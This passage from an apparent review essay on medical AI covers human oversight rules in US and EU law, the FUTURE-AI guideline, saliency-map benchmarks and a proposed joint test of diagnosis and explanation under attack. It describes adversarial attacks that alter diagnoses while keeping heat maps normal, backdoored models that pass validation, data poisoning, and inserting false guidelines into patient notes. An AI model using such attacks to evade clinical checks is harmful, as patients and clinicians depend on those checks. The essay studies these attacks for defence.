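The US exemption for decision-support software depends on clinicians being able to review the reasons for its recommendations independently, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The experiments suggest that such review offers partial protection. Physicians avoided the harmful option at about half of the decision points even when an AI argued for it, while a system acting without a physician would have carried out every harmful recommendation.

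But review is a weak substitute for security. Suppose an attacker tries to change the advice for 1,000 patients, and physicians accept the harmful advice 49% of the time:

| Safeguards | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|
| Physician's review only | 490 |
| Security that stops 90% of the attempts, without review | 100 |
| Both | 49 |

The 90% is invented, and the 49% comes from one experiment, but the arithmetic shows why the law should not treat one safeguard as a reason to drop the other. Barrit and colleagues similarly conclude that expertise and the authority to decide are not enough by themselves to make conversational AI safe.

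The results therefore count most against the US exemption, because software that qualifies for it avoids the FDA's security review. Developers and hospitals still have other security duties, so the exemption does not leave everything to the clinician. The experiment also did not test the exemption directly. Many decisions in neurocritical care are urgent, and the FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions. Under the exemption, clinicians are also supposed to see the evidence behind a recommendation, but the experiment did not compare physicians with and without that evidence.

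The EU's approach is stronger because the AI Act requires cybersecurity as well as human oversight. But if a manufacturer lists physicians' judgement as a safeguard against manipulation, the neurocritical care experiment gives a notified body good reason to ask for evidence that physicians can catch manipulated advice from that system.

Both laws also assume that physicians who can disagree with an AI will form their own view. The US exemption goes furthest, since it treats access to the software's reasons as a way to keep clinicians from relying primarily on it. In the experiment, physicians were free to disagree throughout, but their decisions still depended heavily on the AI's instructions. The same physicians made 83% of decisions correctly when the model steered them one way and only 25% when it steered them the other.

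Fear of being sued may make it even harder for doctors to disagree with an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who do so may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. If so, a doctor who overrides an AI and turns out to be wrong would be worse off in court for using the independent judgement that the safety rules depend on.

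## Testing diagnosis and explanation together: the FUTURE-AI guideline

Physicians catch only some manipulated advice, so developers need to test how a system behaves under attack before hospitals rely on it. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline published in the *BMJ* in February 2025, covers both robustness and explanations. But it lets developers test the two separately, and separate results may not show when a wrong diagnosis comes with a normal-looking explanation, which is the hardest kind of failure for a doctor to notice.

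### How 117 experts reached agreement

The FUTURE-AI Consortium began in 2021 and has 117 members from 50 countries, including AI scientists, clinicians, ethicists and social scientists. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-year process in which the experts voted and commented on proposals in repeated rounds. Eighteen experts from five European medical imaging projects drafted 55 recommendations. A survey of a larger group cut these to 22 and identified 16 points of disagreement. Later rounds widened the scope from imaging to all healthcare AI and brought the total to 30. In the final vote, every recommendation passed with less than 5% disagreement.

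One dispute was over whether developers should systematically test their systems against adversarial attacks. Many experts saw this as a cybersecurity matter, and after four online meetings in June 2023 the consortium grouped it with other security concerns. The consortium also decided not to require third-party clinical evaluations, which it considered impractical on a large scale, so developers may test their own products.

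The process shows what a varied group of experts could accept, but it doesn't show whether following the guideline makes patients safer. The experts rejected many proposals that named specific methods, so the advice tends to be general. The guideline sets no perturbation budget or minimum score for an explanation.

### What the guideline recommends

The guideline's six principles are fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. A seventh category holds general recommendations, including those on security. These are the ones that bear on attacks and explanations, with their ratings for tools meant for clinical use:

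| Recommendation | What developers should do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness 1 | List the sources of variation that could affect the tool, such as different scanners, technical faults and adversarial attacks | Highly recommended |
| Robustness 2 | Train on data that represent the variation in real practice | Highly recommended |
| Robustness 3 | Test the tool under real-world variation and correct weaknesses | Highly recommended |
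| Explainability 1 | Decide with users whether the tool needs explanations, and for what purpose | Highly recommended |
| Explainability 2 | Test whether the explanations are correct, and then how they affect users | Recommended |
| General 2 | Protect patients' data, and protect the tool against attacks | Highly recommended |

The guideline only briefly recommends testing explanations under attack. Under Explainability 2, Lekadir and colleagues say developers should identify the limitations of their explanations, and they give sensitivity to noise or adversarial attacks as one example. They rate 26 of their 30 recommendations as highly recommended for clinical tools, but not this one. A developer could follow those 26 closely and still do little to test a tool's explanations.

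Treating attacks as a security matter also affects who looks for them. In an earlier preprint of the guideline, Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023) suggest firewalls, intrusion detection and regular security audits as protection against malicious attacks. These measures may keep an intruder out of the image archive, but they don't show how the model responds to an altered X-ray. For robustness tests, Lekadir and colleagues suggest repeat scans, scanners from several vendors and artificial noise. A developer could follow all these examples without testing the model against an attack. The *BMJ* text does include defences specific to the application, such as attack detection.

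The experts who opposed compulsory attack tests had a reasonable case. Every hospital has to deal with unfamiliar scanners and blurred images, whereas researchers have not yet documented an adversarial attack on a real patient's scan. But a developer that expects doctors to catch manipulated diagnoses by checking the explanation needs evidence that the explanation still works during an attack.

### What tests of explanations measure

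Location tests measure whether a heat map highlights the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven saliency methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined it again to show how closely experts agree. The researchers scored both the maps and the second group against the reference on overlap (the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either) and hit rate (how often the single most important point fell inside the reference outline).

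Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower. But on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56% higher than the radiologists'. The study's final version came out in October 2022, and Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented it as a warning against relying on such maps.

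The two scores can conflict for the same image. In one example, a map had an overlap score of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit because its brightest point was in the right place. A model can also diagnose well but produce poor maps. The model was excellent at recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

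Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the saliency method was at fault. Suppose a model recognises a chest tube by the dressing that holds it in place. A faithful map would highlight the dressing and score poorly on location, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the tube would score well.

Tests of faithfulness measure whether the highlighted pixels influenced the prediction. Instead of erasing those pixels, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept them and measured how strongly the model still made its prediction as more of the image became visible. On chest X-rays, the scores were:

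| How the pixels were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.711 |
| At random | 0.683 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.639 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.493 |

Grad-CAM, the best method in the location test, did worse here than choosing pixels at random. The researchers thought its maps looked more focused and easier to interpret than its score would suggest, and they advise caution with the measure. Random pixels may do well because they are spread over the whole film and give the model a rough view of the chest, whereas Grad-CAM reveals one region and hides the rest. But a map can look sensible and still be unfaithful, so the researchers' impression doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

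*Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for visual explanations, describes good saliency maps as highlighting the regions that influence a prediction, and so aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning. But when a model reasons badly, a map that accurately shows those regions will not match human reasoning.

Tests of stability compare the maps a method produces for nearly identical images. Repetto and colleagues found a clear group of methods that were robust under attack, but with ordinary image faults, some methods preserved the map's layout while others preserved its individual pixels. The choice of test can change which method looks best. Grad-CAM scored best on location and Guided Integrated Gradients on faithfulness, although the location study did not include Guided Integrated Gradients. A vendor that reports only one kind of score could choose the one that makes its method look best.

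### Why separate scores are not enough

Suppose a laboratory attacks 1,000 scans that a model had diagnosed correctly. Afterwards, 900 keep their diagnosis and 850 keep their explanation. These totals don't show how many scans keep both.

The number can't exceed 850, because only 850 scans keep their explanation. It also can't be lower than 750. The attack changes 100 diagnoses and 150 explanations, so even if it never changes both on the same scan, it affects only 250 scans. In general, if a of n scans keep their diagnosis and b keep their explanation:

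max(0, a + b − n) ≤ scans that keep both ≤ min(a, b)

Two systems at the opposite ends of this range would have the same separate scores, 90% and 85%:

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both unchanged | 750 | 850 |
| Only the explanation changed | 150 | 50 |
| Only the diagnosis changed | 100 | 0 |
| Both changed | 0 | 100 |

In System A, all 100 wrong diagnoses come with the original explanation, so a doctor who checks whether the heat map highlights a sensible area may notice nothing. In System B, every wrong diagnosis comes with a changed explanation, which might look odd enough to make the doctor suspicious. Multiplying 90% by 85% gives an estimated 765 scans that keep both the diagnosis and the explanation, but this assumes the two kinds of failure are unrelated. They may well be related, since one change to the model's internal computation can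 affect both outputs.

Real test results are even harder to combine because researchers usually attack the diagnosis and the explanation separately. A standard PGD test targets the diagnosis and doesn't check the explanation. Repetto and colleagues attacked the explanation and kept only altered images with the same diagnosis, so their test could never reveal a wrong diagnosis with a normal explanation. Scores from these two tests describe different sets of altered images, so even the range of 750 to 850 would not apply.

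### Conflicting definitions of a robust explanation

A joint test needs a definition of an unchanged explanation. Noppel, in a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, found that researchers use the same terms for different requirements, and arranged these requirements in a hierarchy. Each one combines a rule about how similar two explanations must be with a condition on which pairs of inputs the rule covers. There are three rules:

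- the explanations must be identical, apart from their overall scale;
- they may differ by at most a fixed amount, τ;
- they may differ by at most K times the difference between the inputs, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition.

The rule may cover all pairs of inputs, only pairs within the perturbation budget ε, only pairs with the same diagnosis, or only pairs that meet both conditions. A system that satisfies the rule for one set of pairs also satisfies it for any subset, so adding pairs makes the rule stricter. The usual definition of stability, which sets a fixed limit for nearby inputs with the same diagnosis, is among the weakest versions. A system that gave every input the same explanation would be perfectly robust but useless.

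The Lipschitz rule also implies a fixed limit for nearby inputs. If K is 20 and ε is 0.01, two explanations can differ by at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The reverse doesn't hold, because a fixed limit of 0.2 still lets the explanation jump by 0.2 between two almost identical images.

The right choice depends on the attacker. A rule for pairs with the same diagnosis suits explanation-only attacks, which don't change the diagnosis, but it doesn't limit dual attacks. Extending the rule to all nearby pairs would limit dual attacks too, but it would also require the heat map to stay the same when the diagnosis flips from "mass" to "pneumonia", which is what an explanation-preserving attacker wants. Noppel argues that defenders who implement any of these requirements help that attacker. This is clearest for the rules that ignore the diagnosis, since the others allow the explanation to change when the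 diagnosis does.

One remedy is to add the opposite requirement for changed diagnoses, with a second threshold τ′:

if F(x) ≠ F(x′), then distance(g(x), g(x′)) > τ′.

However, Noppel points out that this would suit a dual attacker who wants to change both outputs and doesn't mind how. It would also help a doctor less than it might seem to. The doctor sees only the altered film and its map, so a large change from the original map is a warning only if the new map looks wrong.

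For some explanations, researchers can prove stability instead of testing it. If a network's output surface consists of flat facets, they can calculate how far an image is from the nearest edge of its facet, and a map of the plain gradient cannot change within that distance. This could work even if the hospital doesn't have the original film. If the distance for the film it receives exceeds the largest change the attacker can make, the original must lie on the same facet and have the same map. But each proof covers only one image, and large networks may have facets too small for it to be useful. Noppel lists guarantees for methods that are not based on gradients as an open problem.

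### A joint test

A joint test would attack the diagnosis and the explanation of the same scans and record what happened to each scan. It could work like this:

1. The testers select scans that the model diagnoses correctly and record each diagnosis and explanation. Scans that the model gets wrong without an attack belong in an ordinary accuracy test.
2. They choose the perturbation budget and decide what the attacker knows. To set the limit τ for an unchanged explanation, they run the explanation method several times on unaltered scans, so that a method's own randomness doesn't count as a successful attack.
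3. They attack each scan three times, aiming for an explanation-only, an explanation-preserving and a dual attack.
4. They sort every altered scan into one of the four outcomes, and count a scan as safe only if it kept both its diagnosis and its explanation under all three attacks.
5. They show doctors a sample of the altered scans, mixed with genuine ones, and record which diagnoses the doctors accept.

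The same search can produce all three attacks. Noppel writes each attack as the sum of two terms, one for the diagnosis and one for the explanation. Testers choose which harmful outcome to aim for by setting each term to "keep" or "change".

These invented results for 1,000 scans show what the test adds:

| Type of attack | Both unchanged | Only explanation changed | Only diagnosis changed | Both changed |
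|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-only | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation-preserving | 840 | 10 | 120 | 30 |
| Dual | 820 | 30 | 20 | 130 |

The second and third attacks each change 150 diagnoses, so they would look equally harmful in a test that ignored explanations. Suppose doctors accept 90% of the wrong diagnoses that come with the original explanation and 70% of those that come with a changed one. The explanation-preserving attack then leads to 129 accepted errors (120 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.7), and the dual attack to 109. The real gap could be smaller, since clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study mostly followed a biased model even when its heat maps showed the bias.

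The table alone doesn't show how many scans are safe from all three attacks. The number could be as high as 800 if the attacks succeed on the same scans, or as low as 460 if they succeed on different ones. The testers therefore have to publish results for each scan or count the safe ones themselves.

Testers could adapt the method to language models by adding a false guideline to a patient's notes instead of altering pixels. They would then check the recommended drug and the written rationale separately for changes. Judging whether two rationales give the same reasons is harder than comparing two heat maps, and would probably need clinicians.

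A good result would apply only to the attacks tested. Many defences that looked strong have failed against attackers who knew how they worked, so testers should design attacks for the particular system. Passing the test also wouldn't protect a hospital from a realistic tumour drawn into a scan, because the model and its map would both respond to the tumour correctly.

### Whether medical AI needs explanations at all

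Testing explanations this thoroughly is worthwhile only if they benefit patients. In the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London questioned whether they do. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. For example, they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism. Theories about how treatments work have also often been wrong, and have led doctors to use ineffective or harmful treatments. London argued that when medical knowledge is this incomplete, evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific task can matter more than an explanation of how it works.

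Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised current explanation methods in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. A heat map doesn't show what the model detected in the highlighted area, so the doctor has to guess, and may assume that the model detected what a doctor would have seen. They accepted that explanations can help developers look for general faults in a model, but considered them unreliable for decisions about individual patients. They recommended thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals.

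One reply is that validation can repeat the errors in the data. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more intensively. Validation on similar records would have confirmed it, but a hospital that relied on the model might have sent those patients home. The researchers could see the problem because they used a model whose rules people can read. A clinical trial might also have revealed it, but only after some patients had received too little care.

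Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should use such readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. A readable model's explanation is faithful because it is the model itself. This approach works well for a risk score based on 20 measurements, but it is harder to apply to X-rays, where a single pixel means little to a doctor.

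Other defenders make an ethical argument. Julia Amann and colleagues wrote in 2020 that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens core values of medicine, such as patients' ability to make informed choices. Lekadir and colleagues also consider explanations desirable for medical, ethical and legal reasons, and because they help users decide whether to rely on a tool. But a patient can't make an informed choice based on a false explanation, so this argument supports only faithful explanations.

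The guideline takes a middle position, telling developers to decide with users whether a tool needs explanations. Lekadir and colleagues consider explanations unnecessary for software that only outlines structures in an image but critical for software that makes a diagnosis. Ghassemi co-wrote the preprint.

### Validation under attack

London and Ghassemi's team were mainly concerned with errors that nobody causes deliberately. An ordinary validation study estimates how often a system is right on the kinds of cases that hospitals normally see, but an attacker looks for inputs on which it is wrong. The comparison with aspirin fails here because nobody is deliberately trying to make aspirin fail. The fracture model tested by Najafi and colleagues was 93.5% accurate on ordinary X-rays and never right under attack. A validation study with ten times as many ordinary X-rays would have measured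 the 93.5% more precisely, but it would not have revealed the failure under attack.

Noppel describes attackers who keep a manipulated model's accuracy close to a clean model's so that it passes the checks before deployment. A chest X-ray model with a backdoor might perform well at every hospital that validates it and fail only on films that contain the attacker's pattern.

Explanations may or may not reveal the pattern. Noppel built backdoors that also control the explanation, so the heat map can look normal while the diagnosis is wrong. These attacks required control over the model. A master's thesis he discusses tried to do the same by poisoning only the training data, but the attacker had to alter every batch, and the attack failed if the victim trained the model on a different type of graphics card.

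The case for validation can still hold despite these objections if validation includes attacks. Testers can count changed diagnoses without looking at any explanation. The test is simpler if the product shows no explanations, because testers only have to check whether the diagnosis changes. A developer who adds heat maps should therefore have to show that they help doctors reject wrong diagnoses, including manipulated ones.

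That is a fair demand for an X-ray system, because a radiologist can read the film without a heat map. Explanations are harder to omit from software that recommends treatments. A physician can look up a cited guideline, but may have no practical way to check advice that gives only the name of a drug. Developers of such software should test whether an attacker can change the recommendation and supply a convincing reason for it at the same time.
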